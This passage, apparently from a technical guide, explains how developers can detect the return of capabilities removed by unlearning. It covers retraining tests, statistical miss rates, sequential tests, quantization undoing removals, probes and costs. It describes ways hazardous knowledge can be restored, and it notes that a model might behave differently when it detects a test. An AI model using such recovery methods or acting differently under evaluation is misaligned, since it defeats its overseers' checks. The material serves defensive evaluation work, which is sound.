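| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9% → 55% | 0.55 | 29.2% → 42% | 0.29 |

On Llama, erasing the embeddings roughly halved the recovered fraction. For RMU on Gemma, R hardly changed. The model regained 17 points instead of 13, but its final score was lower, mainly because EMBER had made the initial removal stronger. Comparing only the scores after retraining would have overstated the improvement in resistance.

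The smallest recovery came from combining EMBER with the researchers' own method for editing the rest of the network. On Llama, accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 35%, giving an R of 0.11.

Some of this resistance may come from the model processing the concept's own words less well, which would make the retraining paragraphs less effective. Suslik and colleagues found that incoherent replies were more common when a prompt used words specific to the concept, although this also happened with methods that don't edit embeddings. EMBER edits only English tokens, and the researchers note that it would not suppress the concept in other languages. An English-only retraining test could therefore overstate how thoroughly the concept was removed.

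### Retraining on unrelated data

Another way to avoid teaching the answers is to retrain on an unrelated subject. A comparison of recovery tests on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct used school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biosecurity questions.

The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, an R of 0.92. Its MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement cannot explain the rise. Another version was unlearned by gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so much of the gain probably came from restored general ability. The NPO version rose from 26.8% to 49.3%, but it had been writing incoherent text, which makes its gain hard to interpret.

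The comparison also included two tests that required no retraining. One removed the direction in the hidden states that best separated each unlearned model from the original on forget-set text. This raised the RMU version's score only to 53.9%, well below its score after mathematics training. The other removed the direction that controls refusals. It worked cleanly on only one version, a variant of RMU, where it recovered no knowledge. A developer who tried only the refusal test could have wrongly concluded that nothing was left to recover.

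The written answers were less convincing than the scores. After the first of these two tests, the comparison looked at answers the RMU version had changed, and only 40% of those it examined came with reasoning that supported the right choice. The figure was 63% for questions the model had answered correctly all along, so some of the poor reasoning was a general problem with the model. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern. Developers should read some of the copy's written answers before treating a higher score as a return.

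If a capability returns after a developer retrains a copy on unrelated data, it is hard to attribute the recovery to the new data. But this test doesn't always reveal hidden knowledge, so the developer can also run one with Deeb and Roger's split of the facts.

### Choosing the retraining data and learning rate

If the developer does use related data, its wording and format can affect how much capability returns and how quickly. Yoon and colleagues found that retraining on text worded like the forget set restored the forgotten information almost completely after about 24 steps, while text worded like the test questions had a much weaker effect. Feng and colleagues likewise found that models tended to need fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A dataset that resembles only the canary questions could therefore miss a capability that other text would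 quickly restore. *BLUR* (2025) provides retraining data for four unlearning benchmarks.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also change the test's result. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Lee and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported the highest recovery at each step. A developer should do the same, but with identical settings for every checkpoint, because trying more settings on one checkpoint raises its chance of a high score.

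Small differences may be noise. With two runs of 157 test questions each, Deeb and Roger estimate an uncertainty of up to about 5.5 percentage points. Repeating the test with different splits helps show whether a faster recovery is real.

### Comparing with a model that never had the capability

Even a model that never had the capability will learn something during the test. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models that store facts as networks of linked items, therefore counts only the rise beyond that of a retrained reference model:

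excess recovery = rise in the tested model − rise in the reference model.

If a checkpoint's copy rises from 27% to 45% while the reference model rises from 32% to 38%, the copy's excess gain is 18 − 6 = 12 points. The researchers repeated the comparison with three reference models trained from different random starting points. For every unlearning method they tested, the retrained copy gained more than each of the three reference models, so the excess did not depend on one unusual reference model.

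An unlearned model can also recover less than a reference model. When *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators for 50 steps, every unlearned model recovered less than the reference model on handwritten digits but more on celebrity faces. A developer therefore can't assume that a removal method that resisted retraining on one subject will resist it on another. Slow recovery may also mean that the method made the subject harder to learn rather than removing the knowledge.

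Deeb and Roger criticised relearning time as a measure because it usually has no reliable baseline. Monitoring avoids part of this problem, since the developer can compare each checkpoint's relearning time with that of the model just after removal. That comparison shows whether relearning has become faster, but not how much knowledge the removal left behind.

A later checkpoint might also learn everything faster, perhaps because instruction tuning has made it better at answering questions. To check for this, the developer can retrain a second copy on new invented facts and measure how quickly it learns them. If both learning curves have steepened by a similar amount, the speedup probably has little to do with the removed capability.

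### Handling the retrained copy

A successful test creates a model with the capability the developer wanted to remove, so the copy needs at least as much protection as the original model. The developer should run the test on isolated machines, limit who has access, and keep the copy away from any system that serves users or supplies weights for further training.

After scoring, the developer should keep only the results and delete the copy, any intermediate versions, and any files of LoRA weights, which are small and easy to overlook but contain everything the retraining added. With proxy questions such as WMDP, the test doesn't need to include the most dangerous material. But the copy may still be dangerous even if its training data are harmless. The RMU model, for example, regained most of its biosecurity score after retraining on mathematics problems.

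## How a monitor can miss a return

If a monitor raises no alarm, the removed capability may still be absent, or the monitor may have missed its return. A miss can happen by chance, because several checks share a weakness, because the developer left something untested, or because the tested model differs from the one people use.

### Too few questions

Suppose a removal leaves a model guessing on 100 four-choice questions, so its true score is 25%, and later training raises this to 35%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. By the normal approximation, which treats measured scores as spread in a bell curve around the true one, the alarm threshold is

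25% + 1.645 · √(0.25 · 0.75 / 100) = 32.1%.

If the model's true score is 35%, its measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.35 · 0.65 / 100), or 4.8 points. The threshold is 0.6 standard deviations below 35%, so 27% of the time the model scores below the threshold and the monitor misses the return.

Testing 50 checkpoints this way would produce two or three false alarms on average even if nothing returned. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the 50 tests, leaving 0.1% for each. This raises the threshold for detection, so the monitor misses more real returns.

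| Questions | Threshold, one test | Miss rate, one test | Threshold, corrected for 50 | Miss rate per checkpoint, corrected for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.1% | 27% | 38.4% | 76% |
| 300 | 29.1% | 1.6% | 32.7% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 27.3% | under 0.01% | 29.2% | under 0.01% |

These figures assume that the developer knows the starting score is exactly 25%. If the developer has to measure it with another 100 questions, both scores vary by chance, and the miss rate for a single test rises from 27% to about 54%. Using the same questions both times helps, because a question that is easy for one checkpoint is usually easy for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

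SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of answers. With r = 0.5, the miss rate falls back to 29%.

If the model answers with some randomness, the developer can also ask each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8.

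Rewording the same questions adds less information than the number of questions suggests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If 1,000 questions cover only 100 facts in ten wordings each, and ρ is 0.5, they provide as much information as about 182 independent questions. This correction raises the calculated miss rate from almost zero to roughly half.

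Open questions leave little room for lucky guesses, but a score of zero still doesn't mean that the model knows nothing. With no right answers to n questions, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a model gets all 60 questions wrong, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its accuracy is 4.9%. A model that could answer 1% of all such questions would get all 60 wrong 55% of the time. The developer would need 299 questions for a 95% chance of at least one right answer from that model.

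A score of zero is also weak evidence that the capability is absent if the questions are too hard even for a model that has it. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, meaning a model known to have the capability. The original model can serve as one, although a partial return will be harder to detect than the original capability.

### Adding up evidence over checkpoints

A fixed threshold applied to each checkpoint ignores the scores of earlier ones. Suppose four checkpoints in a row get 34, 36, 33 and 35 of the 100 questions right. None reaches the corrected threshold of 39, but the four scores together are unlikely to be due to luck.

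A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Page introduced in 1954, adds up such evidence. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, gives the formula

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Z_t), with S_0 = 0.

Z_t is the logarithm of how many times more probable the latest result would be after a return than without one. If the model's true score is 35% after a return and 25% without one, k right answers out of 100 give Z_t = 0.48k − 14.3. The sum therefore grows when the model gets 30 or more right and otherwise shrinks, but never falls below zero. In the example, the sum is 2.0, 4.9, 6.5 and 8.9 at the first four checkpoints. An alarm threshold of 6.9 keeps the chance of any false alarm in 50 checkpoints below 5%. The sum first passes this threshold at the fourth checkpoint, which raises the alarm.

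If the true score stayed at 35% for ten checkpoints, the fixed threshold would miss the return at all ten about 6.5% of the time, while the cumulative sum would miss it less than 1% of the time.

Both calculations assume that chance errors are independent from one checkpoint to the next, which is doubtful when the questions never change. A model that always picks C might score 33 every time without any of the removed knowledge, and the sum would raise a false alarm at the fifth checkpoint. The developer should therefore use the score measured after removal as the baseline instead of 25%, and check the threshold on copies of the model trained on harmless data.

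An ordinary significance test also assumes that the developer fixed the amount of data in advance. Checking the result after every checkpoint breaks that assumption. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values, which remain valid however often the developer checks them. In this example, the e-value for a checkpoint is e^Z, and the developer multiplies the values together. If the capability has not returned, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. But a long clean period pushes the product far below 1. After ten clean checkpoints, the product would need about eleven checkpoints at 35% to reach 20, whereas the cumulative sum would need about three.

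Another version of CUSUM needs results from later checkpoints, so it can't warn of a return and can only date it afterwards. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used it to find when a small language model began to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For each checkpoint, they compared the average result before it with the average after it, and chose the checkpoint with the largest difference. The dates are also rough. For nine kinds of grammar that the model learned late, this method put the change at step 20,367 on average, and a second method at step 6,994.

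### Checks that fail together

Running several kinds of check helps less when they miss returns for the same reason. If three checks each miss 20% of returns and their misses are independent, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of returns get past all three. If their misses all have the same cause, all three can miss the same 20%. If half of each check's misses have a shared cause, the combined miss rate is about 10%. Extra checks also raise the false alarm rate, to as much as 15% for three checks that each allow 5%.

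Checks on a model's outputs are especially likely to fail together. *RULER* (2026) tested four unlearning methods that all passed its output checks, which covered accuracy and whether an outsider could tell which examples the model had trained on. Comparing the unlearned models' hidden states with those of a reference model still revealed traces of the forget set in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size. Asking canary questions in several formats helps when the format of a question hides the answer, but not when something blocks the answer in every format.

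Different checks on hidden states can fail for the same reason. A frozen probe and an autoencoder trained on the original model both use old directions, so the same drift can mislead both. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) give the example of a model that had unlearned the phrase "historical fiction" as an answer. Reading its hidden states through fixed output weights suggested that the knowledge was mostly gone, with an erasure score of 0.80 out of 1.

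One test copies the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model, one layer at a time, and measures how much the probability of the right answer drops. It then divides that drop by the drop that a reference model's hidden states cause. The resulting score was only 0.21, because the original model's later layers could still use the shifted states.

The researchers also tried 20 measures on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Copying hidden states separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97, reading them through fixed output weights reached 0.93, and CKA, which can overlook small but important changes, reached 0.65. All 60 were 1-billion-parameter models trained on TOFU's invented authors. Separate AUROCs don't show which measures fail on the same models, which a developer needs to know before combining them.

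The table lists the main shared weaknesses and a check that could cover each one.

| Shared weakness | Checks that may fail together | Possible cover |
|---|---|---|
| The model blocks the answer near its output | Canary questions in any format | Refitted probes, retraining tests |
| The knowledge has moved to new directions | Frozen probes, features from the original model | Canary questions, refitted probes |
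| The change is small beside everything else | CKA, search for the largest weight changes | Canary questions, probes for specific facts |
| The test material omits the part that returned | All checks that use the same material | New questions from another specialist |

Retraining tests are not fully independent of the canary questions, because the developer usually uses those questions to score the retrained copy. If the questions omit a subject, the retraining test then omits it too.

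### Gaps in time and subject

A capability can return and disappear again between two saved checkpoints, as the decline after 40 retraining steps in the TOFU experiment suggests. If a capability came back for 40 steps and the developer saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, there would be a 92% chance that no checkpoint was saved during the return. Storage costs make such gaps common. Manna and colleagues saved checkpoints often at the start of training and less and less often later.

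A brief return does no direct harm if nobody uses the model at that point, but it suggests that the removal was shallow. The developer can investigate a suspicious canary score by testing extra checkpoints around it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) used this approach to find the best checkpoint to release, running a quick set of 19 tests on extra checkpoints around promising ones. Pass counts ranged from 14 to 19 within the same training runs, though with so few tests, some of the variation is probably chance.

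Gaps in subject matter are harder to find. The limit of about 5% from 60 wrong answers applies only to questions like those 60. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no limit on cases outside the tested distribution unless something links them to the tested cases. Without such a link, 1,000 wrong answers about viruses put no limit on how often the model would answer questions about toxins correctly.

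A monitor can also miss a return if it uses only one type of question. Lee, Kim and Jo examined a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Its average erasure score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for questions asking for names, book titles and other details. A developer who used only yes-or-no questions would have greatly overestimated how thoroughly the knowledge had been removed.

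### When quantization restores the knowledge

The tested checkpoint may also differ from the model that people run. Companies often quantize a finished model, storing each weight with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or more. This involves no further training, so a monitor that tests only the full-precision checkpoints will miss its effects.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantizing a model can undo unlearning. They removed news articles and the Harry Potter novels from two language models. With unlearning methods also designed to protect general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. After 8-bit quantization, the results were close to those at full precision.

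Rounding explains the difference. Quantization with N bits replaces a weight w by

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step Δ is 25 for 4 bits, and all weights between −12.5 and 12.5 become zero. For 8 bits, Δ is only about 1.6. To protect general ability, unlearning usually changes weights very little, so many changed weights round to the same 4-bit values as the original ones. This restores much of the original model.

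The table shows scores for questions about the news articles, based on word overlap with the right answers. Both unlearned models were trained with gradient ascent. One was also trained on the retain set, and the other was trained with a penalty for changes to its predictions on that set.

| Model | Forget set: full precision | Forget set: 4-bit | Retain set: full precision | Retain set: 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
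| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Reference | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for testing models that handle both pictures and text, counts a rise after quantization as recovery only if the score on a matched control set does not change by a similar amount. This precaution is sensible, but a monitor using it could miss the recovery in the last row of the table, where the forget score rose by 23.8 points and the retain score by 22.7. Quantization had undone both the intended removal and the accidental damage. The quantized reference model scored only 36.0 on the forget set, so repaired general ability cannot explain the unlearned model's score of 50.9.

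How much quantization undoes a removal depends on the removal method. Removals made with the method in *KUDA* (2026) largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that many removals work only within a narrow range of weight values, so a small shift can undo them. They add rounding errors during unlearning and update only the layers most important for forgetting. For gradient ascent with retain training, this lowered the 4-bit forget score from 50.1 to 28.3, but the retain score also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

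Whether a removed capability returns can also depend on how the developer assembles the model. *DurableUn* (2026) found no recovery at 8 bits and strong recovery at 4 bits for models with a separate LoRA adapter, but different behavior when the adapter was merged into the weights. The method that produced the best forgetting at full precision was also the most fragile at 4 bits. Developers should therefore run the canary questions on the exact version they plan to deploy. If they publish the weights, they should also test the common quantized versions, since users will probably make them.

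### Certifying a removal without a reference model

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied whether a developer can certify a removal without a reference model. They still built reference models to check the certificates. They taught nine small language models four invented facts to forget and four to keep, and repeated this with five random seeds, giving 45 cases. They then made 820 unlearned models.

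The researchers first set fixed limits on how poorly a model could recall the facts it should keep, and on how far it could be from its original state after relearning the forgotten facts. Only 3 of the 820 models met these limits and passed a test for remaining knowledge. But the reference model passed in only 1 of 45 cases, and even the original model broke the limit for kept facts in 41 of them. The researchers could tell that the limits were unrealistic only because they had models with known histories to test them on.

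The test for remaining knowledge worked better. It compares the forgotten facts with similar invented facts the model was never taught. For each fact, it measures how much the prediction error has changed since before the model learned any invented facts. If the error is clearly lower on the forgotten facts, the model probably still knows them. In a separate trial with new wordings, this test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

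The test cannot detect remaining knowledge if it uses too few comparison facts. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Correcting for 20 candidate models requires a p-value of at most 1/400, so the test could never reject a model, however much knowledge remained. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value was 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models. By the same rule, a developer who tests 50 checkpoints needs a p-value of at most 1/1,000, which requires at least ten comparison facts for four planted ones.

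Yang and Yeung also tried to fool their own tests by taking the original model, with all its knowledge intact, and lowering the output scores of the answers it was meant to forget by a fixed amount. This model passed the test for remaining knowledge in 28 of 45 cases. It passed the full set of output checks in 12, even though one check compared its outputs with those of the reference model. These checks missed the knowledge together because they all relied on outputs. The researchers expect that retraining would immediately reveal it.

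The test cannot certify that some kinds of knowledge are gone. When the researchers applied it to TOFU, it rejected every unlearned model. Even a reference model predicted the forgotten authors' details far better than answers to new questions, because the remaining biographies follow similar patterns. The researchers prove that if the retain set may imply some of the forgotten facts, comparison with untaught facts cannot reliably show how much a model should still know. Real subjects are likely to have this problem, since general biology implies some answers about dangerous viruses.

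The limits were then reset using the reference models and the normal variation between repeated trainings. The new limits certified 38 models in 15 of the 45 cases and left the other 30 uncertified. Twenty-nine of the 38 models belonged to the family whose repeated trainings varied most and whose limits were loosest.

### Measuring the miss rate with planted returns

A developer can estimate how often a monitor misses returns by causing some deliberately. The developer plants groups of invented facts in a model, removes them with the method used for the real capability, and makes many copies of the model. All the copies then get harmless further training, and half also have the invented facts restored. Someone who doesn't know which copies had the facts restored runs the usual checks. The miss rate is the share of restored copies that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share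 of other copies that do raise one.

The restored copies should include weak returns, because a complete return is easy to detect. One way to make them is to mix the weights:

mixed weights = (1 − λ) · weights after removal + λ · original weights.

Raising λ from 0 to 1 gradually restores the facts. Yang and Yeung mixed their original and reference models in a similar way, and their test accepted the mixtures more often as the reference's share grew. Mixtures can work badly if the removal moved the weights far, so the developer should also restore some copies by training. Some of that training should use the facts themselves, and some only similarly worded text.

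A small trial gives only a rough estimate of the monitor's miss rate. If the monitor catches all 20 planted returns, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 planted returns without a miss. These numbers assume that the returns are independent, so the developer should vary the facts and the random seeds. By recording the result of every check on every copy, the developer can also measure how often all the checks fail together, which is safer than estimating that rate by multiplying their separate miss rates.

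A monitoring script could fail on a new checkpoint format while training continues. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that software can likewise compile even when a security scanner has failed to analyse it. Developers could detect such a failure by occasionally restoring the removed capability in a copy of the model and sending that copy through the normal monitoring process.

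The measured rate applies only to returns like the planted ones. Invented facts are easier to remove than real knowledge, and results from a few biographies don't show how well the monitor would catch the return of a practical skill such as finding flaws in software. Planted facts also don't test the monitor on parts of the real subject that the canary questions leave out. Kaur adds that a model might behave differently when it detects a test, in which case a trial on cooperative copies would make the monitor look better than it is.

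The developer can test whether the other checks detect the removed capability itself by running them on intermediate versions from a retraining test before deleting those versions. These versions have regained some of the capability, but through brief, deliberately chosen training. A slow return over months of ordinary updates might look different, and nobody has yet measured how often a monitor would miss one.

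## What monitoring costs and which tools exist

Asking more questions at more checkpoints lowers the chance of missing a return, but it also takes more computing time. For any one check,

total time = set-up + number of checkpoints × time per checkpoint.

Set-up includes recording the baselines, training any probes or autoencoders, and measuring how much the scores vary during harmless training. Storage and staff time are additional costs.

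A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 200 checkpoints need 2.8 terabytes. Hidden states need much less space if the developer saves them at only one token position per question. With 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, 1,000 questions take about 0.26 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 52 gigabytes for all 200. A developer who runs short of space can delete the weights of some older checkpoints but keep their hidden states. The developer can then still refit a probe or recalculate CKA for those checkpoints, but can't ask them new questions or retrain a copy.

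Staff time may cost more than computing. Specialists have to write the questions, and someone has to check the grading and investigate every alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, each check run on 200 clean checkpoints produces about ten false alarms. If each alarm takes a day to investigate, the ten would take two working weeks, which is a practical reason to use the stricter thresholds or cumulative sums described earlier.

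### What each method requires

A forward pass runs text through the model once. A backward pass then calculates how changing each weight would affect the prediction error, and takes roughly twice as much computing as the forward pass. Generating text is slow because the model produces one token at a time.

| Check | Forward passes | Backward passes | Text generation | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
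| Canary questions, by letter | One per question | None | No | None |
| Canary questions, by answer text | Up to one per option | None | No | None |
| Canary questions, open answers | One per token written | None | Yes | None |
| Frozen probe | One per question | None | No | Once, at set-up |
| Refitted probe | One per question | None | No | The probe, at every checkpoint |
| CKA | One per passage | None | No | None |
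| Features from one autoencoder | One per passage | None | No | The autoencoder, at set-up |
| New crosscoder | Many, on general text | None through the model | No | The crosscoder, at every comparison |
| TRIAGE | Many | Many | No | None |
| Retraining test | One per question at each point on the curve | One per training example | Only for open answers | A copy of the model |

Several of these checks can share the same forward passes. When running a checkpoint on the canary questions, the developer can record its letter choices and save its hidden states, then use those states for the probes, CKA and the autoencoder. The internal checks therefore add little computing time after set-up. Crosscoders are an exception, since MNEME runs about 200 million tokens through two models for a single comparison.

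Retraining tests need little training. In one experiment in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026), 32 steps of retraining closed more than half of the gap between a model unlearned with SimNPO and the original model. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained their models for about 65 steps, making five passes over 50 documents in batches of four.

Most of the computing in such a test may go into asking the questions. Suppose the 50 documents have 512 tokens each, the model trains on each document five times, and the 1,000 canary questions have 150 tokens each. A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes two calculations per weight for each token, and a training step takes six. Training needs 50 × 5 × 512 × 6 = 768,000 calculations per weight. Asking all the questions once needs 1,000 × 150 × 2 = 300,000, so a recovery curve with ten points needs 3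 million, or about four fifths of the total. A developer can save time by asking the full set only at the start and at the step count chosen for comparison, with a smaller set in between.

TRIAGE, which measures changes in a model's sensitivity to a text, takes much longer. On three A100 GPUs, each evaluation took two to three hours for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and nine to ten hours for Qwen3-32B. Each removal took only 10 to 15 minutes. At two and a half hours per checkpoint, evaluating 200 checkpoints would take 500 hours.

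A reduced version of TRIAGE may be enough for monitoring. Besides sensitivity, the full version measures the curvature of the prediction error, which takes roughly four times as much computing but does not affect the class a model receives. Ataee and Triantafillou also cut the sample from 200 texts to 52. The three models they tested kept the same classes, and the larger sensitivity shifts changed by at most about 4%. The adjacency gap was less stable, changing by 28% for NPO.

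### Predicting test scores

Tests with long written answers are the hardest to repeat at every checkpoint. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They had a checkpoint answer each training question several times (eight for models still in pretraining) and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained a probe to predict that share from the hidden states the question produced. At later checkpoints, the model only has to read each test question once, without writing an answer.

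Their best design, the submodel probe, is a small network that runs alongside the large one. Its state Z at layer k is

Z_k = layer_k(Z_(k−1) + W_k · H_k),

where H_k is the large model's hidden states at the matching layer and W_k converts them to the probe's smaller size. The probe can therefore follow how the hidden states change from layer to layer.

The researchers tested the probes on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They scored each probe by AUROC, which here measures how well it ranked questions the model got right at least half the time above the others. For one checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, the submodel probe averaged 0.789, compared with 0.581 for a linear probe and 0.580 for a prediction from the model's error on the question. The submodel probe's scores ranged from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval, a programming test for which the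 researchers had only 64 test questions.

Probes trained early in pretraining still worked on much later checkpoints, both for OLMo 3 and for Apertus, another openly published model.

| Model | Probe trained at step | AUROC at that step | AUROC at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 800,000 | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.778 |
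| Apertus 8B | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 |
| Apertus 8B | 2,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.768 |

The predicted success rates were less stable than the ranking. For the Apertus probe from step 400,000, the average squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the last checkpoint, compared with 0.109 for a probe trained on that checkpoint. An old probe may still rank the questions well but give a poor estimate of how many the model can answer.

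Liu and colleagues report that the probe cuts the time per check from about one hour to three minutes, or more exactly from 0.78 to 0.05 hours. Checking 200 checkpoints would then take 10 hours instead of 156. Preparing the probe takes another 8.4 hours, which raises its total to 18.4 hours. The probe saves time overall from the 12th check onwards.

The saving per check is greater for models that write longer answers, but so is the cost of collecting the training answers.

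| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Collecting answers | Training the probe | Speed-up per check | Checks needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 15.6 times | 12 |
| Instruct | 35.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 61.4 times | 11 |
| Think (writes long reasoning) | 112 hours | 2.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 |

Score prediction may save nothing on an ordinary set of canary questions. The six benchmarks had about 17,500 test questions, so at the base model's speed, 1,000 questions with answers of similar length would take less than three minutes. Multiple-choice questions would take even less time. Score prediction is more useful for capabilities that need long tests, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

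### Whether such a probe would notice a return

An AUROC of 0.75 is too low to pick out a few questions that a model can answer again. If the probe's scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unanswerable questions catches only about 24% of the answerable ones. If the model regained the answers to 20 of 1,000 questions, the probe would flag about five of them, along with 49 that the model still cannot answer.

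The average prediction is not precise enough either. Those 20 questions would raise the true score by two percentage points. On an unaltered OLMo 3 checkpoint, the probe predicted an average of 51.6% when the true figure was 49.8%, an error almost as large as the change it would have to detect. A constant error would cancel out when comparing checkpoints, but the Apertus results suggest that the error can drift.

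Liu and colleagues also tested the probe on models they had damaged by adding random noise to the weights. With the stronger noise, the true score fell by 20.5 points, from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the predicted score fell by only 6 points. If the probe understated a rise by the same proportion, a ten-point rise would look like about three points. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760. The probe may mostly detect which questions are hard, and that changes little when the model gets better or worse. A steady AUROC therefore doesn't mean that a probe can track a model's ability.

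Just after a capability is removed, the model gives few right answers for a probe to learn from, so the developer would have to train the probe on the original model. A probe that read only the first 16 of OLMo 3's 32 layers still reached 0.773, which means that much of the information it uses appears well before the output. If a removal blocks answers only near the output, such a probe might keep predicting success even though the model's answers are wrong.

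A developer could still use score prediction to choose which checkpoints should get a long test. The developer should first run the probe on the intermediate versions from a retraining test and check whether its predictions rise with the true scores.

### When to run each test

The following schedule is an inference from these costs and from how quickly capabilities returned in experiments. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

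| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Canary questions by letter and answer text, both control sets, frozen and refitted probes, CKA on the forget and retain sets |
| After an alarm, and at the end of each training stage | Held-back questions, open answers, tests of neighbouring checkpoints, feature tracking, common quantized versions |
| Before release | Retraining tests with several datasets and learning rates, and canary questions on the exact version to be released |

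A short retraining test takes little computing, but it comes last mainly because each successful test creates a model with the removed capability. If outsiders can fine-tune or download the model, a small retraining test at the end of each stage is worth the risk. Without it, the developer may learn only at release that the capability has become easy to restore. A company's safety policy or the law may require evaluations at other times, and the developer can run the removal checks alongside them.

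Suppose a training run has 200 checkpoints, ten alarms and three stages. If the routine checks take five minutes per checkpoint, the fuller tests take one hour for each alarm and each stage, and the final retraining tests take ten hours in total, the schedule needs about 17 + 13 + 10 = 40 hours. Running everything at every checkpoint would take about 2,200 hours.

This balance should shift towards extra checkpoints early in each stage if the capability was removed by unlearning, and towards screening the new training data if it was removed by filtering.

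### Published tools

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete free toolkit for testing removals. It combines the benchmarks TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, the last of which is based on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It also has 16 measures and three kinds of stress test: relearning, quantization and probing. The toolkit had nine removal methods by June 2025, and the paper's later published version lists 13.

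Some of the measures in locuslab's code repository *open-unlearning* (2024) need reference models, which the repository supplies for TOFU. For each of four Llama models, it offers one version trained on all of TOFU's invented authors and three that each leave out a different share of them. For a real removed subject, the developer would have to supply the reference results.

A toolkit with many measures may still include unreliable ones. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a set of TOFU facts and 30 without it, then checked whether each measure could tell the two groups apart. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the right answer, reached an AUROC of only 0.79. A model can raise its ROUGE score by repeating the ordinary words of an answer while getting the fact wrong.

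The LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, runs standard tests on many kinds of model and is the most convenient base for asking canary questions. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues released version 0.4.12 in May 2026 as *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*. It can load models through Megatron-LM, a framework for training large models, so a developer may not need to convert every checkpoint. EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models* offers a preview of version 0.5, which still accepts existing test files.

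Updates to a tool can change scores even when the model stays the same. Version 0.4.12 fixed a reading test that left out the body of the question, a science test that corrupted answers containing brackets, and a median calculation that returned an arbitrary value. A developer should therefore use one version for the whole training run or, if an update is unavoidable, retest the baseline models with the new version.

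In April 2024, Li and colleagues corrected formatting errors in the WMDP questions, removed some very long cybersecurity questions, and dropped some biosecurity questions that had too little potential for misuse. Scores from before and after that change are not strictly comparable, so the developer should keep a local copy of the questions. The current set is in the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

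| Tool | Input | Output | Models tested or supported | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenUnlearning | A model, benchmark data and, for some measures, reference results | Removal scores and stress-test results | Llama 2, 3.1 and 3.2, Zephyr, Phi, Gemma | Active in June 2025, later upkeep unclear |
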